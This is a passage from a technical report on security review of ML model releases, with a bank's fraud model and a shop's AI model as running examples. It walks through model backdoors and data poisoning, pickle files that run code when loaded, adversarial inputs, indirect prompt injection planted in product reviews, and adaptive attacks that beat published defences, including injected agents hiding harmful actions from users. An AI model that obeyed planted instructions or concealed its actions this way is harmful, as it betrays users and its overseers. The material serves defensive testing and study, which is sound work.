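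The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced that guidance, known as SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same text. The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and is considerably looser. It drops the annual minimum, and the timing of validation now depends on several factors, including how often and how much a model changes. Validation still generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may start using the model earlier if it takes precautions such as limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

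Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the new guidance. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

The bank's fraud model falls within the new guidance, which covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic (able to act on its own). The guidance lets a bank decide how to handle frequent changes such as weekly retraining. A bank could validate the training process thoroughly once, then check each week's output against limits it has set. It could also do very little, and an examiner would have few grounds to object based on the guidance alone.

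The guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a bank's version of the shop's assistant. In November 2026 the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that applies mainly to such systems. The framework suggests classifying them by the consequences of failure, how much authority they have to act and how closely people oversee them, more than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

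Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the OCC's framework, under which a bank may reassess each use before deployment and again after a material change. The bank may also record the system's purpose, the data it can open and the actions it can take. Governance may include "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates", which amounts to a sign-off. The framework creates no requirements for banks, but it is a fair indication of what an examiner will ask about.

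Neither the FDA's plans nor bank validation can replace a security review. Bank validators compare a model's output with what happened, and a device maker tests its software on scans that resemble those of real patients. But attackers choose unusual inputs. If a fraud ring plants a backdoor that responds only to one merchant's name, the model can pass every accuracy test because that name never appears in the test data. A pre-approved change plan for security therefore needs attack tests as well as accuracy tests.

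### Harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

There is good evidence for reviewing a language model again after retraining, even when the new data is obviously harmless. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken that training.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) showed that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on public collections of everyday instructions and helpful answers. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. After fine-tuning on the Alpaca collection, the rate of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. One likely explanation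 is that training on thousands of examples in which the model always answers weakens what it had learned about when to refuse.

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024) found that some harmless-looking training data weakens a model's safety much more than the rest. In it, He, Xia and Henderson searched ordinary training sets for the examples whose effect on the model was most like that of harmful ones. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 of these made it comply with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples. Many of the damaging examples were lists, bullet points or maths questions, which a reviewer would have seen no reason to object to.

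Safety scores also vary from one fine-tuning run to the next. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues made seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up and got surprisingly different safety scores (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025). If that holds generally, a good result for last month's version is weak evidence about this month's, even when the training procedure is almost the same.

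Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are old models, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones. Refusing dangerous requests is also different from resisting prompt injection, which worries the shop more. The bank's fraud model doesn't refuse requests at all, so the finding doesn't apply to it. Still, the evidence is clear enough to show that if the shop ever fine-tunes a language model on its own polite customer conversations, checking the conversations will not be enough. It will also need to repeat the attack tests on the fine-tuned model.

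### A rule with tiers

An organisation can combine these sources into a rule that sorts changes by their possible effect on security. The table below shows one version, based on the bank's and the shop's changes.

| Change | Review before release | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| New architecture, data source or purpose | Full security review | The named signatory |
| Routine retraining inside a pre-approved change plan | Automatic data checks, accuracy tests and attack tests | The named signatory approves the plan, and each version that passes goes out under it |
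| New wording in a prompt | Attack tests on the whole assistant | A security engineer with delegated authority |
| New tool, wider access or a new source of retrieval data | Full review of the new connection | The named signatory |
| Move to a supplier's new model | Full set of tests, plus a check that existing controls still work | The named signatory |
| Supplier's change without notice | None possible beforehand; full set of tests on discovery | The named signatory decides whether the service stays up |

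A new architecture needs a full review because the old attack tests may no longer suit the model. A new data source needs one because it lets new people influence what the model learns. If the bank starts buying customers' location histories from a data broker, anyone who can tamper with the broker's files can also tamper with the fraud model. Adding this data might take only one extra line of code in the training program, so a rule based on the size of the code change would not trigger a review.

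For routine retraining, the plan has to be specific enough that software can check whether a release falls inside it. The bank's plan might fix the training program and the list of data sources, set a minimum share of known fraud that the model has to catch, and cap the attack success rate at 15%. It would also need an expiry date, say after six months, and a way to confirm that the files in service are the ones that passed, usually by comparing file hashes. Under such a plan, the new version that let through 30% of disguised payments would not have counted as routine, and its release would have stopped automatically. The CISO and the head of card payments would still have had to settle their disagreement.

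The plan should limit changes relative to the last version that had a full review, as well as to last week's version. If it only barred the attack success rate from rising by more than one percentage point a week, a model that started at 10% could reach 36% after 26 weeks without breaking the rule.

The plan also needs an emergency procedure. If a new scam appears, the bank may want to use a retrained model the same day, before the full attack tests have finished. A sensible approach, given in the 2026 bank guidance, is to use the model early, tell the people who rely on it what is missing, and limit it or monitor it more closely in the meantime. For example, the bank could let the new model block only gift-card purchases and leave all other payments to the old model until the tests are done.

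### Prompts, tools and retrieval data

Changes to the shop's assistant are harder to sort because most of them involve no training. Suppose a manager adds a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to do whatever it can to calm an angry customer. Although the line doesn't mention security, it might make the assistant more willing to give an angry caller the delivery address on an order. Nobody can reliably predict this from the wording, but automated attack tests can run in minutes, so it is reasonable to delegate the approval.

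A tool is a function that the assistant can call, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. New tools deserve more caution than new wording because they change what an attacker can gain. When the assistant can only answer questions, a successful prompt injection might expose a customer's address. Once it can issue refunds of up to $200, the same attack can steal money, and a thief can repeat it hundreds of times overnight, even if the model and its attack success rate haven't changed. This is the OCC's point about authority to act, and a reason to measure the consequences of an attack as well as its chance of success.

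Retrieval data means the documents that the assistant looks up while composing an answer. They may change hourly, so a security review of each new document is impractical. The shop can instead approve each source according to who can write to it. For example, only staff can edit the returns policy, but anyone can post a product review, which could contain hidden instructions for the assistant. Connecting the assistant to product reviews therefore needs a full security review, though each new product review after that does not.

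### When the supplier changes the model

The ETSI standard requires the shop to run evaluations again on any released model it intends to use, and to tell its users before it updates the model. It recommends but does not require that the supplier help customers evaluate changes, for instance by offering previews and versioned access, which lets a customer stay on a particular version until it chooses to move. With versioned access, the shop can hold back the new model until it passes the shop's own review, like any other release. But the supplier will eventually retire the old version, so the shop can postpone the move but can't refuse it unless it finds another supplier or switches the assistant off.

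Testing the new model's answers may not be enough. Conco argues in *Your AI governance policy should survive your next model change* (2026) that access rules, logging and human approval often depend on settings in the old model's platform. Conco describes a hypothetical product team that expects a simple technical approval because the users, the data and the business process are staying the same. Conco works for Check Point, which sells AI security products, and the article offers no data to support the argument. Still, the advice takes little effort to follow. A team would list the controls that the current platform provides and confirm that each one works on the new platform.

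If the supplier changes the model without telling anyone, the shop has no release to stop, so the gate doesn't help. The shop can only try to notice the change quickly, for example by sending the assistant the same 300 test requests every night and comparing the results. If it revealed another customer's details in 3 of them last month and in 21 last night, something has probably changed. A rise from 3 to 5 could be chance, since language models often answer the same question differently. Nightly tests will catch a broad change in behaviour but may easily miss a narrow one. The shop should therefore also try to get a contract that requires the supplier to tell it about changes, though a small customer may not have the bargaining power.

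Whoever proposes a change has an interest in calling it routine, so the proposer should not be the only person to classify it. The bank's release software can do some of the sorting by comparing the model's data sources and architecture with those in the plan, and blocking the release if either differs. It can't judge whether the model's purpose has changed. If the payments team starts using the fraud score to decide which customers may have an overdraft, the change won't appear in any file, and the bank may now have a high-risk credit system under the EU AI Act.

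### How many reviewers it takes

The main argument for tiers is the time it would take to review every release. Suppose the bank has 40 models and retrains each one weekly, which makes 2,080 releases a year. If a person spends six hours reviewing each release, the total is 12,480 hours. A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year after holidays and training, so the bank would need about seven full-time reviewers. Six hours is also short compared with Microsoft's Final Security Review.

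If all 40 models have pre-approved change plans and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each model's weekly test report, the reports take 520 hours a year. One release in 20 falls outside its plan and gets the six-hour review, which adds 104 × 6 = 624 hours. The security team also reviews each plan thoroughly twice a year, at 20 hours a time, which adds 1,600 hours. The total is 2,744 hours, or about one and a half reviewers. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of building and maintaining the automatic tests, which could be considerable.

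The saving depends heavily on how many releases fall outside their plans. If the share were 30% instead of 5%, the six-hour reviews would take 3,744 hours and the total would rise to 5,864 hours, more than three full-time reviewers could handle. A bank that had hired only two would soon have a queue, and the easiest way to shorten it would be to raise the limits until more models passed. A change to a plan's limits should therefore need the same signature as the plan itself, from someone who isn't responsible for the length of the queue.

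## Tying the approval to the exact model

Suppose the CISO approves the bank's new fraud model on Friday. On Saturday an engineer notices that the training program skipped a day of payments, so he reruns it and saves the result under the same file name, overwriting the approved model. The model that goes live on Monday may well be better, but nobody has tested it against attacks, and the test report describes the one it replaced.

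The approval has to identify the model files themselves, in a way that a computer can check. A version number doesn't reliably identify the approved model, because people can forget to change it. A record of the code and data isn't enough either. Training usually involves some randomness, so two runs of the same program on the same data can produce different weights.

### What goes into the evidence package

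The evidence package is the set of records that the signatory sees before approving a release and that the organisation keeps afterwards. For the two running examples, it might look like this:

| Item | Bank's fraud model | Shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Scores card payments; owned by the head of card payments | Answers questions about orders; owned by the head of customer service |
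| Data sources and dates | Card payments and disputes, 1 to 7 June | No training data; can look up orders and the returns policy |
| Code version | Exact version of the training program | Exact versions of the prompt and tools |
| Base model | Last week's fraud model | Supplier's model, by version name |
| Training settings | Number of passes through the data, random seed | Unknown to the shop |
| Test results | 28 of 200 disguised payments got through (14%) | 3 of 300 test requests revealed another customer's details |
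| Approver | Signatory of the pre-approved change plan | CISO |
| Expiry date | End of the change plan | Six months after approval |

The inventory entry states what the model is for, so a reviewer can notice when someone uses it for something else. The code version and training settings let the bank repeat a suspicious training run, although the result may not match exactly. Test results need to identify the files and the set of attacks the testers used, because a fall in the attack success rate from 20% to 14% doesn't show an improvement if this week's attacks were easier.

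The data dates and the base model are most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the bank discovers in June that a fraud ring fed it misleading payments in the second week of March. Each week's model starts from the previous week's weights, so every version since then may have inherited the problem, even if its own data was clean. Rolling back one week would not help, so the bank would have to return to a version from early March, which it can identify from the package.

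An expiry date stops an approval from lasting indefinitely, but it can also prevent a rollback. If the bank's systems enforce the date, the model version kept for rollback needs a valid approval too.

### From the end of training to the live service

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight in a model file gives a completely different one. There are about 10^77 possible hashes, so nobody can realistically construct a second file with the same hash.

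On its own, a hash mainly protects against accidents, because an intruder who can replace the model file can probably also replace the hash stored beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer computes the signature from the hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

The bank could combine the two as follows:

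1. When training ends, the training system hashes every file in the model artefact and writes the hashes into a list called a manifest.
2. The training system signs the manifest.
3. The testers check that signature, test those files, and sign their results together with the manifest's hash.
4. The signatory signs a short statement that approves the model with that hash until a given date. For a routine release, the release software can issue the statement under the change plan.
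5. Just before loading the model, the serving system checks the signatures and the date. It then hashes the files on its own disk and compares the results with the manifest. If anything differs, it refuses to load them and the old version stays in service.

Saturday's model would fail at the last step, because nobody signed an approval for its hash.

The timing follows *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. CoSAI advises producers to sign a model as early as possible, since an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. It advises users to check the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again immediately before loading it.

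The serving system also needs a list of the people and systems whose signatures it accepts. If any engineer can add a key to that list, or turn off the check during an outage, an unapproved model can still go live. The bank should control changes to the list as tightly as it controls the signing keys.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published a standard format for these signatures in June 2025. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, one signature covers the whole set of files, so nobody can combine approved weights with a different configuration unnoticed. The signature is stored in a separate file and works with any model format. An organisation can use its own keys or Sigstore, a service that avoids the risk of a stolen long-term key by issuing short-lived certificates tied to the signer's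 identity.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also lists Google's Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the signing format. At launch, the format did not cover details such as training data sources and hardware, but its developers planned to add them.

If the training system signs the model, an attacker who controls that system can get a malicious model signed. Something similar happened with ordinary software in the Sunburst attack, when intruders altered Orion while SolarWinds was building it and SolarWinds then signed the result.

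Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework that grades protection against this kind of tampering. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

- Level 0 has no requirements.
- Level 1 requires a record of how the producer built the package, which helps to find mistakes.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign that record, which protects against tampering after the build.
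- Level 3 requires a hardened platform, which protects against tampering during the build.

Version 1.2 also has a separate track for source code. If the bank treats training as the build, a fraud model that a data scientist trains on a laptop and copies to the server can reach level 1 at best. Even from a level 3 rating, the bank couldn't tell whether the training data was sound.

### AI bills of materials

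A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to see which systems contain that component. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets.

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a set of minimum elements for such lists. The 50 elements, in seven groups, include the model's hash, the model it was fine-tuned from, the training techniques, the origin of each dataset and the results of security tests. They cover much of the evidence package, but none records who approved the model or when the approval expires, so an organisation has to link its sign-off to the list.

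Despite their name, the G7's minimum elements are not mandatory. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, argue that the document therefore can't serve as a baseline, and that some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. Software for writing the lists is more developed. The two main formats for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, can describe models and datasets, and OWASP CycloneDX published its *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* (2026) in March.

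The rules for ordinary software are firmer, and they apply to AI software too. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to provide a software bill of materials. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published in July 2026 with 17 partner organisations, added a hash for each component and a signature from the list's author, though this document is also guidance.

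The suppliers of the most widely used models often disclose the least. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest suppliers treat their training data as a trade secret, and they recommend recording the gap as a "known unknown". Without that record, a signatory can't tell whether the supplier refused to answer or nobody asked. They also warn that a list of components can't fully capture how a system behaves, especially one that calls outside tools or looks up new data.

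### Files that run code when somebody loads them

Suppose the bank's model team wants a public model that converts merchant names into numbers for the fraud model to use. The team would probably get it from Hugging Face, the largest model hub, where anyone can publish a model.

Many of these models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and each file contains instructions for rebuilding them. The instructions can call almost any Python function, so a malicious file can run commands on the computer that loads it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025.

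Loading a model to measure its accuracy runs whatever code the file contains. The bank should therefore scan the file first, then load it on an isolated machine without access to customer records or signing keys.

Most scanners read a model file without loading it and search for functions on a list of dangerous ones. This is quick, but the list is never complete, and harmless models use some of the same functions. Other tools load the model in isolation and monitor what it does, for example by checking whether it opens a network connection.

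Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a tool of the second type, called ModelShield. They used it to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600 for that hub. One gave its author remote control of the victim's computer, and users had downloaded it 108 times in the three days before ModelShield detected it.

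Ali and Case then ran four existing scanners on the same 41 models. They also compared all five tools on an older collection of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Scanner | Found among the 41 from Hugging Face | Found among the 84 in the collection | False alarms among the 252 harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 (89%) | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 (94%) | 16 |
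| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 (2%) | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 (98%) | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 (100%) | 47 (56%) | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the first column was guaranteed, because the 41 models are the ones it found. A fairer check used 10,000 of the models. At least one of the four other scanners flagged 565 of these, and manual inspection confirmed that 8 of the 565 were malicious. ModelShield had caught 5 of the 8. Its low score on the older collection is less worrying than it looks, because 23 of the 37 files it missed did only harmless things when they ran, such as printing a message.

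ModelScan found 89% of the malicious files in the older collection but only 29% of the recent ones, so a scanner's high detection rate on known samples may not carry over to new files. False alarms are also a problem. In the sample of 10,000, the four scanners together flagged about 70 harmless models for every malicious one. A reviewer who has to check that many warnings by hand may soon start approving them without looking.

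A second study suggests that malicious models are rare. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports that a tool flagged 23 of 77,974 models from Hugging Face, or about one in 3,400, and that the researchers confirmed all 23 were malicious. They manually inspected only the flagged models, so the true rate could be higher.

A clean result may also mean that no scanner could read the file. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) uploaded malicious test files to Hugging Face, with its permission, for *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. Two were in a format that none of the site's scanners supported, and the site labelled both "Safe". The evidence package should therefore name the scanner and confirm that it supports the format. Users may not think to check this, since 39 of the 53 practitioners surveyed in the same study said they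 would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with scanners.

Developers also use models that scanners have flagged. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started with 16,977 flagged models and found 3,757 of them referenced in more than 5,000 public code repositories. They found no sign of provenance checks in the recurring code patterns around these references. The study is better evidence of missing checks than of harm, because many of the flagged models may be harmless given the false alarm rates above. Some organisations may also run their checks elsewhere, such as in their release systems.

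### What safer formats fix

SafeTensors, a format Hugging Face released in 2022, removes the main danger of pickle because its files store only the weights, with no instructions to run. For models still in pickle, the machine-learning library PyTorch has a restricted loader that allows only a short list of functions. It has been the default since late 2024, but Kellas and colleagues found that 15% of the popular pickle-only repositories they sampled had at least one model it could not load. Some libraries turn off the restricted loader so that their models will load.

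A safe weights file can still come with unsafe code. New model designs often need their own Python files, which run when a user loads the model and agrees to trust the code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories containing such code across five hubs. An attacker who takes over a trusted publisher's account could change the code without touching the weights. The bank should review the code, include it in the manifest, and load its own approved copy instead of downloading the latest one each time.

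Formats that describe a whole model as data can also be unsafe, because the loading software still has to turn the description into a working program. Digregorio and colleagues found six vulnerabilities in two such systems, Keras and Skops, each of which let a malicious file run the attacker's code. The maintainers have since fixed them, but only users who install the updates are protected, so the package should also record the version of the loading software.

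Converting an old model to SafeTensors also has drawbacks. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that developers often run into errors and compatibility problems, and worry that the converted model won't behave like the original. Conversion also changes the file's hash. The bank should convert the model before testing it, so that the results apply to the file it will use.

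### What the package cannot show

If data poisoning has taught the bank's model to ignore a certain pattern of theft, the training system will still hash and sign the model, and the serving system will load it. The model can miss those thefts even if its file is in SafeTensors format, scans clean and has a complete bill of materials.

A signed record can also be wrong. If the data team signs a statement that it removed duplicate disputes when it did not, the signature is still valid. But the signature does show who made the statement, so the bank can go back to them and decide whether to rely on their next one.

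The shop can hash its own prompt, tool code and settings, but it can't hash the supplier's weights because it never receives them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group advises the author of a bill of materials to enter the model's hash as "unknown" in this situation.

If the supplier offers versioned access, the usual substitute is version pinning, in which the shop requests a fixed version by name instead of a general name that the supplier points at its newest model. The shop can put the pinned name in its approval and have its release software reject any other. This prevents an accidental upgrade, but the shop can't verify that the name still refers to the same model. The supplier could keep the weights and change a content filter, or run the model at lower numerical precision to save money. The shop's nightly tests could miss either change.

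Besides requiring notice of changes, the contract should define what the supplier may change without changing the version name, and how long the supplier will keep the pinned version available. If the supplier won't disclose details, the shop can ask for a written assurance or an outside assessment, which Friedman and Leiserson suggest as alternatives for questions about training data. If the shop can't get such terms, the signatory can record that they are relying on the supplier's word for the model's identity, and set an earlier expiry date for the approval.

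## Tests on the finished model: hostile inputs and data leakage

A signed manifest shows which model the bank is running, but not how that model treats a disguised payment. To find that out, testers have to send inputs to the finished model and study the outputs. Some tests use hostile inputs that imitate an attack. Others look for leakage, where someone who sees only the outputs can work out private data or copy the model.

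### Robust accuracy

The fraud model is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, in this case payments to allow and payments to block. Its accuracy is the share of test inputs that it sorts correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still sorts correctly after the worst permitted alteration of each one. For n test inputs:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ min 1[f(x′) = y]

The sum runs over the test inputs. For each input x with correct answer y, the minimum runs over every permitted alteration x′, including no change. The bracket equals 1 if the model's answer f(x′) is correct and 0 otherwise. An input therefore counts as a failure if even one alteration produces a wrong answer, even if the model resists thousands of others.

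Testers have to decide which alterations to permit. For images, researchers often permit a tiny change to every pixel. Payments are different, because a thief controls some of the fields and not others. Suppose a much simplified fraud model adds up points and blocks any payment that scores 60 or more:

- 1 point for every $20 of the amount
- 15 points between midnight and 5 a.m.
- 20 points if the customer has never used the merchant
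- 25 points if the goods are going to a new address

A thief with a stolen card can choose the amount and time of a purchase, but won't bother with less than $300. The thief can't change where the customer has shopped before or have the goods sent to the customer's own home.

| Fraudulent payment | Score as first attempted | Lowest score the thief can reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 at 3 a.m., new merchant, new address | 100 | 60 | Still blocked |
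| $900 at 2 a.m., new merchant, nothing to deliver | 80 | 35 | Gets through |
| $700 at 1 a.m., familiar merchant, new address | 75 | 40 | Gets through |
| $600 at noon, familiar merchant, new address | 55 | 40 | Got through anyway |

The model blocks three of the four payments as first attempted, so its accuracy on them is 75%. Its robust accuracy is only 25%.

That figure depends heavily on which changes the testers allow. If they let the thief change only the time, the model still blocks three payments and its robust accuracy is 75%. If they also let the thief change the amount and rewrite the customer's shopping history, which no real thief could do, robust accuracy drops to zero. The evidence package should therefore list the fields the testers changed and the limits they used. Altered fields also have to stay consistent with each other. A thief who splits $900 into three payments of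 $300 also raises the number of payments on the card that hour, which a real fraud model would probably detect.

The bank should measure robust accuracy on fraudulent payments alone, since honest customers don't disguise theirs. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a model that allows every payment is 99.9% accurate overall. On fraud alone, robust accuracy is 100% minus the attack success rate, provided the testers also count payments that would have got through undisguised. The new version let through 60 of 200 disguised payments, so its robust accuracy is at most 70%. A better disguise might have worked on some of the other 140.

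### Searching for the worst alteration

When an attacker can change only a few fields, testers can try every combination. If a thief can choose among 20 amounts, 24 hours and 10 types of merchant, each payment has 4,800 possible versions, so 200 payments have 960,000. Testing them all takes 16 minutes at a millisecond each and gives an exact result for those choices.

For larger problems, the tester has to search for inputs that cause errors. In a gradient-based attack, the tester uses the model's weights to calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the model's error, then changes the input in the direction that increases the error. The simplest version does this once, while stronger versions repeat it in many small steps and bring the input back within the permitted limits after each one.

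Outside attackers don't have the model's weights, and neither do testers checking a supplier's model, but both can use a query-only attack. They send altered inputs, observe the model's scores or decisions, and keep the alterations that bring it closer to a mistake. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues (NIST, 2025). Attackers can also train a substitute model, find adversarial examples for it, and try them on the real one, which often works because different models tend to make similar mistakes.

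The bank has the model's weights, so it should use them in its tests where it can. This gives the tester an unrealistic advantage, but the aim is to find weaknesses before a thief does. If the fraud model consists of decision trees, which have no useful gradient, the bank can use a query-only attack instead.

Real attackers often use simpler methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages criminals use to steal passwords. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign of mathematical optimisation. The bank's fraud investigators should therefore contribute tricks they have seen thieves use. An automated search limited to amounts and times would miss, for example, a thief who first makes a few small purchases to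 establish a history.

### What protection costs

Developers can make a classifier more robust through adversarial training, which adds altered inputs with their correct answers to the training data. But this usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Zhang and colleagues measured both effects in a case study of their SecMLOps framework. They used a model that finds pedestrians in street photographs, trained on 2,975 images from German cities and tested on 500 others. The defended version combined adversarial training with three other techniques. The table gives the miss rate, the share of pedestrians the model failed to find, averaged over several limits on false alarms.

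| Condition | Miss rate without defences | Miss rate with defences |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned training data | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| One-step gradient attack | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| One-step attack and DeepFool together | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences also raised the average processing time per image from 39 to 47 milliseconds. In a separate experiment, doubling the strength of the adversarial training raised the miss rate from 16.35% to 23.65%, and training took 450 passes through the data instead of 320.

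Whether the defences are worth using depends on how often attacks happen. They raise the miss rate by 1.5 percentage points when there is no attack and lower it by 20.7 points under the one-step attack. If a share p of images is under attack, the defences reduce total misses when 20.7p is greater than 1.5(1 − p), or when p exceeds about 7%. Attacks on street cameras are probably much rarer than that, though a deliberate attack could be worse than an ordinary miss. Attacks are probably more common in fraud detection, because every fraudulent payment comes from someone with a reason to disguise it.

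These results probably overstate how well the defences work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks may not cover the full range of threats. They also did not report an attack designed to beat their combination of defences, the kind of test that NIST considers necessary. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

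The case study's security policy also sets a pass mark. A model must keep at least 80% of its baseline performance under attacks of a stated strength, and both the data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer must approve each version. The defended model passes easily if performance means the share of pedestrians found, which falls from 88.6% without an attack to 85.1% under the one-step attack. It arguably fails if performance means the miss rate, which the same attack raises by 31%. The policy's thresholds also match results the team had already obtained. A bank should define the measure precisely and set its pass mark before anyone sees the results.

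### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The usual measure for a language model is the attack success rate. Testers need to define success precisely for each attack. In a test of the shop's assistant, an attack might count as successful if the assistant sends a customer's address to anyone else.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model break its designer's rules, for instance by asking for instructions to make a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else tries to turn the system against the user. NIST uses the terms slightly differently. It calls an attack direct prompt injection when the user types the hostile instructions, and indirect prompt injection when a third party plants them in something the model reads.

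The shop needs to test for both kinds of injection, because a customer could type a request for someone else's address or hide it in a product review. Jailbreaks matter less to the shop. An offensive poem from its assistant would be embarrassing, but it wouldn't surprise the customer who asked for it.

In a typical prompt injection test, testers give the assistant an ordinary task and plant a hostile instruction in something it has to read. They then check whether it followed that instruction. They also measure how many ordinary tasks it completes, because an assistant that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

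Software can reliably check whether an assistant called a particular tool with particular details. Judging whether a written reply reveals sensitive information is harder, so testers often use another language model to do it. Nasr and colleagues warn that these automated judges can be unreliable, and they checked all their own successful attacks by hand.

An attack success rate also depends on what the testers divide by. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and usually hide it from the user. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions for judging and 8,648 successes. The success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission.

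All 13 models in the competition were vulnerable. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. But even at a rate of 0.5%, an attacker who tries 200 times will succeed about once on average, and successes in the competition kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate.

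The competition was in some ways easier than a real attack, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they could not adapt an attack over several turns, as a persistent customer could. Participants also had to hide the attack. If a compromised assistant gives a normal-looking reply, customers won't complain, so the shop has to monitor what the assistant does with its tools as well as what it writes.

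### Why fixed tests overstate safety

The easiest way to test for injection is to run a fixed set of known attacks. *AgentDojo*, one of the most widely used sets, contains 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, along with prewritten attacks. However, a defence trained to block these attacks may not stop new ones.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using adaptive attacks, in which the attacker sees how the defended system responds and adjusts the next attempt. They used automated search, reinforcement learning, gradients and human testers, choosing whichever method seemed most likely to work against each defence. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

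| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Human testers did even better than software. On a selected group of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a competition collectively succeeded every time. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it compares one program with the best efforts of many people.

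A sceptic could object that these attackers were unusually powerful. They had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, could see a filter's suspicion score for each attempt, advantages that a small shop's customers don't have.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this objection. Its automated attacker is told only whether each attempt succeeds, not which defence it faces, and gets a small number of tries. PIGuard, a filter that screens text for injections, blocked all the fixed attacks on an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adaptive attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% against the same filter with more information and a different set-up. The gap between fixed and adaptive results therefore varies in size, but it remains even with a weaker attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*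 (2026) reports a similar pattern on a small open model, where adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on fixed ones.

An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the strength of the defence. *RAISED* (2026) describes running an automated attacker against a newly trained defence. The attacker made no progress because none of its attempts gave it any information about how to improve. The researchers declined to count this as evidence of robustness, and a signatory should be equally cautious about a report in which the attack found nothing. A useful check is to run the same attacker on an undefended assistant first, because failure there too would show that the problem is the attacker.

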